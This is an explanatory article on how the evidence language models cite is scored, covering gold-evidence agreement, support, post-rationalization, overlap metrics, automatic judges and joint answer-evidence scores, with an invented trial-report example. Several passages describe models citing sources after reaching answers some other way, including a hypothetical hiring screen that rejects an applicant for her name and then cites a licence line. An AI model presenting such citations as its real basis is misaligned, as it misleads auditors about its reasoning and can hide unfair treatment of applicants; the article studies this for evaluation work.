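# Whether the evidence language models cite tracks their accuracy and shows their reasoning

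## What a cited passage can show about an answer

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. Their replies can be fluent but wrong, so developers often have a model support its answer with a passage that readers can look up and compare with what it wrote. Good evidence might make the answer more likely to be right, and it might also show how the model arrived at it. A citation can do one of these without the other, though people tend to conflate them.

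Output that cites evidence has at least two parts, an answer and a pointer to the evidence. The answer may be a sentence of prose, a label such as "low risk", or a value extracted from a document. The pointer may be a quotation, a sentence number, a document identifier or a region of a page. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on the practice and found that most pointers are coarse. The pointers are to whole documents in 43% of the studies, paragraphs in 40% and single sentences in 12%. Some systems also add an explanation in the model's own words, which needs to be judged separately.

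### A trial report

Medical reviewers rate clinical trials for risk of bias, the chance that the way investigators ran a trial distorted its result. One thing they look for is allocation concealment. If the staff who enrol patients can find out which treatment comes next, they can steer sicker patients away from it, and the groups stop being comparable. Take an invented trial report, ten sentences long:

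1. The trial enrolled 240 adults with asthma at four clinics.
2. A computer program generated the random order of treatments.
3. Sealed opaque envelopes, numbered in sequence, contained the assignments.
4. Participants took the study drug or a placebo every day for twelve weeks.
5. The drug and placebo tablets looked identical.
6. The main outcome was the change in lung function.
7. A pharmacist with no other part in the trial held the envelopes until each participant had enrolled.
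8. Until enrolment, in other words, the envelopes stayed with an uninvolved pharmacist.
9. Eleven participants withdrew before the last visit.
10. The analysis covered everyone who had enrolled.

The question is whether the investigators concealed the allocation. Human annotators answer yes and mark sentences 3 and 7 as the basis for their answer. Passages marked this way are called gold evidence. A model also answers yes, but cites sentences 3 and 8. Its answer is correct, but sentence 8 is not in the gold evidence, even though it contains the same information as one of the sentences the annotators marked.

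Real benchmarks look much like this. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,048 items from 659 trials. For each item, the model receives numbered sentences and must return the numbers of the evidence sentences and a risk label. The gold sentences are those that expert reviewers quoted to justify their own ratings.

### Agreement, support and use

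Agreement is how closely the cited passages match the gold evidence. In the trial example it is partial, because the model cited sentences 3 and 8 and the gold evidence is sentences 3 and 7. Support is whether the cited passages, read on their own, back the statement they are cited for. Sentences 3 and 8 do so as well as 3 and 7 would. Use is whether the model relied on the cited passages to produce its answer, which readers cannot determine from the output.

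A model can cite exactly the gold evidence without supporting its own answer. Suppose it answers *no* and cites sentences 3 and 7, which annotators marked as evidence for a different answer. Gold sentences can also fail to fully support a correct answer, because annotators choose them with the whole document in view. Sentence 7 describes a pharmacist holding some envelopes, and a reader who has not seen sentence 3 cannot tell what the envelopes are for. Missing context may also have been a problem when Huang and colleagues gave one model only the gold sentences. Its accuracy was 61.38%, 2.84 percentage points lower than with a fuller, retrieved context. They suggest that the isolated sentences left out information needed for the decision, though they made the comparison in a single run and treat it as a diagnostic.

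A cited passage can support an answer without matching the passage annotators chose, as in sentence 8. This may be common, because documents repeat information and annotators stop when they have found enough. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built *ROBOTO2*, a data set of trial assessments in which each question has at most one gold passage. In the test set, annotators had marked a passage for only 442 of 4,403 answered questions. Models sometimes scored better with paragraphs found by a search than with the annotators' own, which Chintalapati and colleagues attribute to gaps in the gold evidence.

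One example from Huang and colleagues concerns missing outcome data in a trial of two treatments for a skin disease. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave the correct label, "low", and cited sentences 5 and 6, but the gold evidence was sentence 3 alone. Huang and colleagues class this as a "blind guess" and conclude that the model did not use the relevant evidence. But sentence 5 describes, among other things, how the investigators filled in missing data, and sentence 6 describes which patients each analysis included. Sentence 3 records a decision to recruit 256 patients. The model's citations seem to bear on missing data more directly than the gold sentence does. Even if the annotators were right, zero overlap shows only that the model cited different sentences from the ones they chose. The model could have relied on sentences 5 and 6, on sentence 3 without listing it, or on none of them.

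The opposite error is to assume that the model used a passage because it supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked to name the capital of Germany and given a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model could take the answer from the document. It could equally produce "Berlin" from its training, where that fact appeared many times, and then cite the document because it matches. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization: the cited document fully supports the answer, but the model didn't use it to reach that answer. The same could happen with the trial report. If most of the trials in the model's training data had concealed allocation, "yes" would be a good guess before the model processed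 the report, and it could then easily find sentences 3 and 7 to cite.

A citation can be only loosely connected to the answer it accompanies, as a case in Khan and Bhuyan (2026), *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, shows. They pasted four words of a model's answer about who played the Joker into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model repeated the answer but now cited the cartoon summary.

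A model can also use a passage that doesn't support its answer, where "use" means only that the passage causally affected the answer. Suppose the model answers yes because of sentence 5, about the identical tablets, and cites that sentence. Identical tablets keep people from learning which treatment a patient is taking after the trial has begun, but they don't hide the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients. The citation accurately reports the basis of the answer, but the model confused these two safeguards and happened to get the right result. Wallat and colleagues would not call this citation faithful, because their formal definition requires the document to support the statement as well as causally affect it.

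Papers use terms inconsistently, so a metric's name doesn't show which property it measures. Huang and colleagues use "evidential faithfulness" for agreement. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" for support, but Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, use it for a score of overlap with reference citations, which is a measure of agreement. Schreieder and colleagues offer a helpful classification. Their "citation" metrics compare the cited sources with a gold standard, while their "attribution" metrics test whether a source backs the text, which requires no gold evidence.

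### Internal and external faithfulness

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, argue that a cited passage can help someone check a model even though it is hard to establish that the model used the passage. They divide faithfulness into two kinds, by analogy with internal and external validity in experiments. Internal faithfulness is how much the evidence reveals about the basis for a prediction. External faithfulness is how well the correctness of the evidence indicates the correctness of the prediction.

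They concede at the outset that evidence a model supplies on request is "intrinsically unfaithful", because the model generates it as further text next to the label and nothing in the procedure ties one to the other. They claim that an auditor can often do without this internal kind of faithfulness.

They illustrate this with a made-up case from content moderation. Someone posts a comment praising the barbecue at a new restaurant, with a mild swear word for emphasis, and the model labels the comment for removal. When the model explains the label in its own words, it describes the swear word as a personal attack, and an auditor who sees only that explanation has no grounds to overturn the decision. When the model has to quote its evidence instead, it returns the sentence about barbecue, which plainly attacks nobody. The quotation is enough to show that the label is wrong, even though the auditor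 learns nothing from it about the computation inside the model.

The same logic applies to reviewing many reports. Chintalapati and colleagues report that a trained reviewer needs over thirty minutes to assess one trial report with the current version of the standard tool. A reviewer with several hundred machine-labelled reports could read only the cited sentences, then fully assess just the reports where those sentences are irrelevant. This works only if irrelevant evidence accompanies wrong labels often enough to be worth the effort. One does not have to cause the other. A badly written report might lead the model to pick both the wrong label and the wrong sentences, and checking the sentences would still help the reviewer find the errors.

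This advantage has drawbacks. External faithfulness is a property of a model on a body of documents, not of a single answer. No known mechanism maintains the association between correct evidence and correct answers, so it may weaken when the documents or the model change. Elbakian and Carton found that its strength varied considerably between data sets. It also depends on what counts as correct evidence. A reviewer who demanded agreement would flag the trial example for its sentence 8 and spend half an hour confirming a correct answer, while one who checked for support would let it pass.

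Some audits need internal evidence of how the model reached its decision. Suppose a model screening job applications rejects a candidate and quotes a line showing that she lacks a required licence. The quotation is accurate, and the rejection may be correct by the employer's rules. But an auditor can't learn from the quotation whether the model marks down applicants with foreign names, because the model could have rejected her for her name and found the line about the licence afterwards.

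### How systems produce a citation

How a system gets a citation limits what the citation can show about whether the model used the source. Systems differ in where the source text comes from and when the citation appears. Of the approaches in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues that draw on external sources, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes and 18% retrieve them afterwards. In another 20%, the user puts the document into the prompt, as in the trial example.

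The tool that Chintalapati and colleagues built for trial reports retrieves passages before it answers. It splits an uploaded report into paragraphs and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with the reviewer's question and selects the three paragraphs whose vectors are closest to it. A language model then receives the question and those paragraphs, and writes an answer with a short explanation. The reviewer sees all of this on one screen, with the retrieved paragraphs serving as the evidence. Unlike some citations, these paragraphs were certainly part of the model's input, but that doesn't show that the model used them. In the example they show, the question is whether carers knew which treatment each participant was getting. One paragraph describes an independent pharmacy and concealed allocation. The other two discuss asthma scores, and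 it is hard to see what they could have contributed to the answer.

**Cite while answering.** The model writes the citation in the same pass as the answer, either as a marker after a sentence or as a list of sentence numbers beside a label. It may work from retrieved documents or, as in the trial example, from a document in the prompt. Because a model generates text from left to right, the sentence numbers can influence the label only if they come before it, although the sentences they point to may influence it in either order. Even when the numbers come first, they may not determine the label, since the model has already processed the whole document and may already be likely to produce a particular label. Wallat and colleagues expect this method to be more faithful than adding citations later, but they don't treat that as certain. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined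 the internals of one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that its decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the document and in the question.

Some systems have the model draft an answer without citations, then search for passages that fit each claim. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because the search cannot have shaped a draft that was already complete. The model may still have drawn on the cited document if it was also in the prompt, but the citation is not evidence that it did.

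Adding citations after the answer is written can still do well on support. Saxena and colleagues compared this method with citing during generation on four data sets, and two human experts checked whether the cited evidence backed every claim in an output. Averaged over data sets and methods, the evidence backed every claim in 78% of outputs cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during generation. These averages cover quite different systems. On one data set of factual claims, citing during generation overlapped more with the reference citations (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the claims. Still, a buyer who compared these systems only on human-rated support would, on average, pick the method whose citations reveal least about how the model reached its answer.

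## Scoring the cited evidence

A simple program can check whether a quoted sentence exists in the source. Checking whether the model cited the right sentence requires a document that someone has already annotated. Checking whether the sentence supports the claim requires a person or program that understands both, and careful people differ on these judgments. Systems that do well on one of these checks often do badly on the next.

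### Whether the quotation exists

Checking that cited evidence exists in the source is trivial when a model returns sentence numbers, as in the trial example, because any number from 1 to 10 points to a real sentence. Quotations take more work to check because a model can make them up. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,211 questions about 494 scientific papers, with a program that searches each paper for the quotations a model attributes to it.

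A plain search for the quoted text rejects too many correct quotations, because software that extracts text from a PDF splits words at line ends, puts spaces inside them and alters quotation marks. A model may correctly quote "envelopes" where the extracted text has "envel- opes". Imran and Solanky clean up both texts in the same way before comparing them, and if the texts don't match, they compare them again without any spaces. They decided against comparing the texts by meaning, because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

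Citation accuracy here is the share of a model's quotations that the program finds. Across eight models, each answering the same 100 questions, it ranged from 0.700 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.845 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model judge gave the same answers between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 for factual accuracy, even though the program couldn't find 15.5% to 30% of each model's quotations.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, noticed that models often copy a passage with a few words changed. A quotation can therefore be missing from the cited document without being invented. One version of their system, FullCite, repairs these quotations by finding the most similar passage in the document and accepting it if the overlap is at least 0.7. Overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both passages divided by the number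 that appear in either.

That tolerance is generous. Suppose a model quotes sentence 3 of the trial report as "Sealed transparent envelopes, numbered in sequence, contained the assignments", when the real sentence has "opaque" instead of "transparent". The two versions share eight of ten distinct words, for an overlap of 0.8, but staff could read the next assignment through a transparent envelope. The repair would presumably restore the original sentence. The reader would then get a genuine quotation, but the evaluator would no longer see that the model had misquoted it.

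### Agreement with the gold evidence

Let C be the set of passages the model cites and G the set of gold passages. Four scores are in general use:

- Precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|, the share of the cited passages that are gold.
- Recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold passages that the model cited.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
- Jaccard = |C ∩ G| / |C ∪ G|, the passages in both sets divided by the passages in either.

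In the trial example, the model's citations (3 and 8) and the gold evidence (3 and 7) share one sentence, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. Jaccard is 1/3 because the two sets contain three distinct sentences in total. Jaccard always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so on a single answer it gives partial overlap a lower score than F1 but adds no information. A model can raise its recall simply by citing more sentences. If it cited all ten, its recall would be 1, but its precision would be 1/5 and its F1 1/3.

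Evaluators also choose whether to average the F1 scores of individual questions or pool the sentences from all questions before computing F1. Suppose a model cites the only gold sentence for one question and one of ten gold sentences for another, and cites no other sentences. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.18, and their mean is 0.59. Pooling gives 0.31 because the second question contributes ten of the eleven gold sentences.

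Sentences are a convenient unit, but quotations can start or stop in the middle of one. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven data sets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed a score that gives credit for near matches. For each cited span, they divide the number of words it shares with a span people marked by the number of words in either span. A result above 0.5 counts as a match, and they compute an F1 score from the matches.

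Sentence 7 of the trial report has 17 words. A model that quotes only "held the envelopes until each participant had enrolled" covers 8 words, or 0.47, which is below the 0.5 cutoff, so it gets no credit. If it quotes "A pharmacist with no other part in the trial held the envelopes", it covers 12 words, or 0.71, and gets full credit, even though this quotation omits when the pharmacist released the envelopes. DeYoung and colleagues also compute precision and recall word by word, which avoids the cutoff. The two quotations have word-level F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.83.

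People don't agree perfectly on the evidence either, and a model's score means little unless we know how much they differ. DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with a reference annotation, again word by word, and found an F1 of 0.87 on a small sample of factual claims but only 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. A model with an F1 of 0.6 on those questions is about as close to the reference as a person is.

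A citation score can depend more on the size of the text unit being scored than on the scoring formula. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored the same citations twice, once for naming the right document and once for how much the quoted snippet overlapped with the gold snippet. With a plain prompt, the small open model Qwen3-8B had a document F1 of 58.1 and a snippet F1 of 6.2 on biomedical questions, and 56.4 and 5.6 on ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields. A baseline that writes its answer and then searches for evidence had the highest document F1 in the comparison, 93.7 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Its snippet F1 there was 75.1. On ExpertQA, its document F1 was 82.5 and its snippet F1 was 32.7.

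These high document scores are less impressive because ASQA questions in this test come with an average of 1.6 documents, which leaves little room to choose the wrong one. The snippet scores are also weaker evidence because GPT-5.4-mini extracted the gold snippets for ASQA and ExpertQA, and the researchers then corrected them by hand. Only the biomedical set had human snippet annotations from the start.

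Repairing near-verbatim quotations sometimes made a large difference. Qwen3-8B's snippet F1 on ASQA rose from 12.8 with the plain prompt to 61.9 with the version that repairs them. Its document F1 also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0. Better wording alone wouldn't explain that second increase, so the two runs probably differed in some other way too.

### Questions with no gold evidence

Recall is undefined when the gold set is empty, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. One convention scores the model 1 if it cites nothing and 0 if it cites anything, which can produce badly misleading scores. In ROBOTO2, the collection of trial assessments, most of the test questions have no marked passage, so a system that never cited anything would score 0.90.

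Many researchers drop these questions instead. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, left out claims that the sources didn't contain enough information to decide. This avoids giving models unearned credit, but it also means they aren't penalized for citing a passage when there is nothing to cite.

The sensible rule is to average agreement only over questions that have gold evidence, report how many there are, and score the rest separately. The separate score should include only questions for which annotators looked for evidence and found none, because a blank in the data may just mean that nobody filled it in.

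ResearchQA has a version of this separate score for questions that rest on a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none. A model passes if it refuses to answer or if every passage it quotes is in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 passed 87% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b passed 48%. This rule detects invented evidence, but a model that accepts the false premise and quotes a real but irrelevant sentence would still pass.

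### When one fact appears in several places

Sentence 8 of the trial report repeats sentence 7, and a model that cites sentence 8 loses half its marks. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens in two benchmarks built from long, real documents with text, tables and charts. One question is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The gold evidence is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that cites page 34 gets no credit.

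In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the gold evidence. In the other, 28% had a passage outside the gold evidence that was enough by itself to establish a required fact. Claude, a language model, did the annotation. Two human reviewers checked 60 questions and confirmed nearly all of the copies Claude had found, but they found copies in some of the questions it had marked as having none. Correcting for these misses raises both figures to about a third, although the correction is based on very few questions.

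The remedy is to score citations by the facts they support instead of by their locations. Yuan and colleagues list the facts that an answer needs and, for each fact, every passage that is enough on its own to establish it. A cited passage counts towards precision if it is a gold passage or a copy of one. A gold passage counts towards recall if the model cites it or if the model's other citations cover all of its facts.

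The trial answer depends on two facts. Sealed opaque envelopes held the assignments (sentence 3), and an uninvolved pharmacist kept the envelopes until enrolment (sentence 7 or 8). Both of the model's citations are now valid, so precision is 1. Together they cover both facts, so recall and F1 are also 1. Jaccard becomes 1 too if sentences 7 and 8 count as a single item.

Adding sentence 8 to the gold set would not be enough. The model would then have cited two of the three gold sentences, for an F1 of 4/5, and would lose marks for not citing the same fact twice.

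ResearchQA allows for copies in a similar way. Each question lists the sections of the paper that an answer must draw on, with alternative passages for each section. Citing one passage per section is enough. A model that covers two of three required sections scores 0.667. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and selected the alternatives, so any suitable passage it left out counts as wrong.

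Yuan and colleagues then re-scored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 questions. Mean F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.601. Among the 65 systems that had scored at least 0.5, the new method reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1-mini from 10th to 21st. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th.

Most of the change in ranking came from recall. The gold passages often repeat each other, so the original score favoured systems that cited every copy. The two systems that fell cited about five passages per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited two or fewer. A small part of the change came from precision, because the systems that rose had been penalised for citing copies outside the gold set, but crediting those citations alone hardly changed the ranking. Anyone who used the original ranking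 to pick a system with precise citations would have been partly selecting for systems that cite many passages.

Finding all the copies is laborious, and the easier methods performed poorly. Only 21% of the passages linked to a fact by matching key numbers and phrases established that fact. Two small open models did better as judges, but one of them missed 24 of the 49 copies in which an image restated a text or a text restated an image. Stronger models might manage the task, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test any.

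### Whether the passage supports the statement

Support can be scored without gold evidence, so it is the only practical score for most open-ended answers. The standard formulas come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers with a citation after each sentence. The formulas use an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. E(text, s) is 1 if the statement s follows from the text, and 0 if it doesn't.

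- Citation recall is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and E(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its statements.
- Citation precision starts from irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if E(that passage alone, s) = 0 and the remaining citations still support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

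Despite their names, neither score compares anything with gold evidence. A statement with no citation has a recall of 0, even if it is true.

To apply this to the trial example, an evaluator has to turn the "yes" into a sentence, such as "The investigators concealed the allocation". If sentences 3 and 8 together support this statement but neither does alone, recall is 1. Precision is also 1, because removing either sentence leaves the statement unsupported, so neither is irrelevant. If the model also cites sentence 5, about the identical tablets, precision drops to 2/3, because sentence 5 doesn't support the statement and the other two are enough without it.

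The assumption isn't safe. Neither sentence mentions concealment, and the conclusion follows only if the reader knows that sealed envelopes held by an independent party are an accepted way to achieve it. A strict entailment model might well classify the conclusion as unsupported even though a medical reviewer would accept it.

ALCE also treats support as all or nothing. If a model writes that the trial enrolled 240 adults at four clinics in Spain and cites sentence 1, recall is 0 because sentence 1 doesn't mention Spain. Precision is also 0, as it would be for a citation to a random sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related failure, in which one passage supports a whole sentence and a second supports only half of it. ALCE counts the second passage as irrelevant, though most readers would find it reasonable to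 cite.

Citation precision can depend heavily on the formula used to compute it, so two papers that both report it may not be reporting comparable numbers. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores under both ALCE's metrics and its own revised versions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, precision was 39.5 with ALCE's formula and 72.3 with the revised one, while recall hardly differed (23.7 and 26.1).

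A system can also get a high support score without answering the question. When Gao and colleagues copied the top search result and cited that result as the source, the citation scores were almost perfect. This is one reason to combine evidence scores with answer scores.

More recent evaluations usually replace the entailment model with a general language model that follows written instructions. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cited but Not Verified* to evaluate research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report with links. They tested 14 models and checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim.

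For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant. The share of citations that backed the facts they were cited for ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. An open model had the lowest share of all 14 models, at 24%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations backed the facts. A reader who checked only that its citations were real and on topic would rarely have found a problem.

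Onweller and colleagues call the last score factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't contain it. Their method of pairing claims with links may also add some failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant only for the final sentence.

They also varied how much the agents could search. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, its support score fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so an evaluator who used only those two checks would have missed the decline.

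### How often automatic judges are wrong

Any of these support figures could change with a different judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled.

| Judge | Supported citations it accepted | Unsupported citations it rejected |
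|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

All but one of these judges reject at least half of the good citations, and that one accepts almost half of the bad ones. Three of the judges produce graded scores, and those scores separate good citations from bad ones about equally well. These three differ mostly in their cutoff for accepting a citation.

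Goo and colleagues then gave all five judges the same set of answers from research agents. The judges marked between about 3% and about 18% of the citations as unsupported. The graded judges also flagged different citations. Their agreement on what to flag was 0.27 to 0.30, so if two of them each flagged 100 citations, they would have fewer than a third in common.

To correct for a judge's errors, an evaluator needs error rates measured on citations from the system under test. If a judge accepts a share *a* of supported citations and rejects a share *r* of unsupported ones, and the true unsupported share is *u*, then it will flag *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *a*) of all citations. Given *a*, *r* and the flagged share, one can solve for *u*. The error rates from the labelled test don't apply to the agents' citations, presumably because the test's claims were harder to judge. The DeBERTa model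 accepts only 25% of supported citations in that test, so at that rate it should flag at least 75% of any collection, even a flawless one, but none of the judges flagged more than about 18% of the agents' citations.

Newer judges look much better in some validations. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three of them with a human annotator on about a hundred claims, and each agreed with the annotator on 90% to 95% of them. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that the annotator called unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Two people who labelled 49 claims agreed on 88% of them, so the judges didn't have much room to do better. The researchers chose the claims so that Gemini's verdicts were half supported and half unsupported, so the agreement rate could be different in an ordinary mix.

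Other validations are less encouraging. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had 15 researchers assess 80 claims and found that the model judge agreed with them on whether a claim was fully supported only 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. These figures imply that the judge's share of fully supported claims was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%.

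GPT-4o was too strict in one of these tests, and this judge was too lenient. The models and instructions differ, but the definition of support probably accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, had already found that older entailment models had the most trouble with partial support. Using 12,681 human judgments, they measured how often a model gave the more supportive of two citations the higher score. The best model did so 93% of the time when comparing full support with no support, but only 74% when comparing partial support with no support.

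A model that agrees with annotators on one set of labels may not agree with them on another. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini to make five kinds of judgment about citations and compared its answers with the majority judgment of three annotators. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance, was between 0.79 and 0.88. That is good evidence that the model can make those five judgments as the paper defines them, but it wouldn't justify using the same small model to decide whether a trial report shows concealed allocation.

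Goo and colleagues suggest accepting an imperfect judge and limiting how often it misses unsupported citations. The evaluator collects *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest, and picks a tolerated miss rate α. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 labelled citations and a tolerance of 10%, that is the 90th score. If the evaluator flags everything at or below it, a new unsupported citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

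The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. If they are subtler, more will go unflagged. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good citations get flagged, which could be most of them if the judge is weak.

### Citation markers and the answer score

Citations can also corrupt the score for the answer itself. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether a wrong hint in the conversation would lower a small model's accuracy. Accuracy appeared to fall sharply, from 154 correct responses out of 400 without the hint to none out of 400 with it.

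When they read the responses, they found that every one scored as wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for. The program that extracted the answers had kept the marker, so the text did not match the reference. Once they deleted the marker, all 800 responses were scored as correct. The hint had changed how often the model added a marker but had no effect on its accuracy.

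An error like this is especially harmful when studying how citations relate to accuracy. The program marks an answer wrong because it carries a citation, so citations will correlate with wrong answers however good the evidence is. Pagadala and colleagues found a similar problem with units in another run, where answers such as "115 students" failed because the reference list had only the number. They recommend reading a sample of the responses that the program scored as failures, which was enough to reveal both problems in their own work.

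## Scoring answers and evidence together

In the trial example, the model's answer is correct, which scores 1, and its citations have an F1 of 1/2. An evaluator can report the two scores separately or average them to get 0.75. A strict joint score gives credit only when both the answer and the evidence are right. This output would score 0, or 1 if the evaluator accepts sentence 8 as a copy of sentence 7.

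Separate scores for answers and evidence measure how good each is, but not how often correct answers come with good evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and cite complete evidence for 60. All 60 of the first model's answers with complete evidence are correct, so its joint score, the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence, is 60%. The second model cites complete evidence for only 40 of its correct answers and for all 20 of its wrong ones, so its joint score is 40%. The two models have the same separate scores, so any weighted average of those scores is also the same. A reviewer who rechecked only the answers with incomplete evidence would find all 20 of the first model's errors but none of the second's.

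### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets an evaluator decide how much each part of an output matters. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that searches scientific papers for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its magnetic moments point. The total score is weighted 45% for correctness, 25% for detail, 15% for whether the order the model is most confident in is current, and 15% for citation integrity. Citation integrity covers whether the cited papers exist, whether they have been retracted, and whether their abstracts support the claim.

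The same language model answered for 18 materials under three conditions: from memory, with the abstracts from one search, and as the full agent, which searches repeatedly and opens papers.

| Condition | Correctness | Detail | Top order is current | Citation integrity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.536 | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| One search | 0.743 | 0.411 | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.676 |
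| Full agent | 0.874 | 0.730 | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.839 |

Sun and Peng tried 1,771 sets of weights, and the full agent ranked first with every one. The ranking of the other two conditions depends on the weights. If detail made up half the total weight and the other parts shrank in proportion, memory would score 0.61 and one search 0.59. Memory does well on detail partly because the evaluators could compute that score only for materials where the model got at least one order right. This excluded three of the 18 materials for the memory condition and one for the single search.

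Because citations make up 15% of the total score, an answer could score 0.85, more than the full agent's average, even if every citation in it were worthless. A total like this is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but readers can't conclude from a high total that the citations are good.

The two parts also aren't fully independent. Reporting a magnetic order that isn't in the answer key normally lowers the correctness score, but Sun and Peng waive the penalty if the order applies under conditions the key doesn't cover, such as high pressure, and a cited abstract supports it. The waiver is fair because the key is incomplete, but a good citation can then raise the correctness score. The scoring rule itself therefore creates some association between the two parts.

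### Strict joint scores and "not enough information"

In automated fact-checking, a system labels a claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information" and submits evidence for the label. Benchmarks for this task often use strict scores that cover the label and the evidence jointly. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) sets out the rules of three such benchmarks. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to research questions that a system must answer from a large pool of papers.

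| Benchmark | What earns credit | "Not enough information" |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | The right label, with the required evidence among up to five Wikipedia sentences | The right label is enough |
| FEVEROUS | The right label, with a complete group of gold evidence among up to five text items and 25 table cells | The same evidence requirement applies |
| SciFact | Scientific abstracts with the right label and the right supporting sentences | The system leaves the abstract out of its submission |
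| LitTraceQA | The right papers, evidence locations and answer | The benchmark defines no such label |

To meet FEVEROUS's evidence requirement, a model must cite a complete group of evidence, but it can also cite extra sentences. Suppose the annotators of the trial report had marked sentences 3 and 7 as the only complete group. A model that cited sentences 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 would pass, while the model that cited 3 and 8 would fail.

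SciFact's score is an F1 over abstracts, 2C / (P + R). C is the number of abstracts with the right label and evidence, P is the number the system submitted as supporting or refuting the claim, and R is the number of relevant abstracts in the gold data. A correct "not enough information" label adds nothing to C, but it keeps an irrelevant abstract out of P.

These differences can greatly change a cautious system's score. If a system labeled all of 100 claims "not enough information" and was right about 30 of them, it would score 30% under FEVER's rule and between 0 and 30% under FEVEROUS's rule, depending on the evidence it submitted. It would score 0 under SciFact's rule because it never submitted an abstract. For claims whose correct label is "not enough information," FEVER's joint score therefore measures only label accuracy, which is another reason to score those claims separately.

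LitTraceQA tests whether a system can find the right papers, point to the evidence in them and answer correctly. For one question, the system has to fill in a table showing how much two robotics methods reportedly improved success rates, and on how many real-world tasks. The correct answer is 28% on 12 tasks for one method and 42.5% on 4 tasks for the other. For ordinary text, the system only has to identify the page containing the evidence, so it can point to the wrong sentence on that page and still pass.

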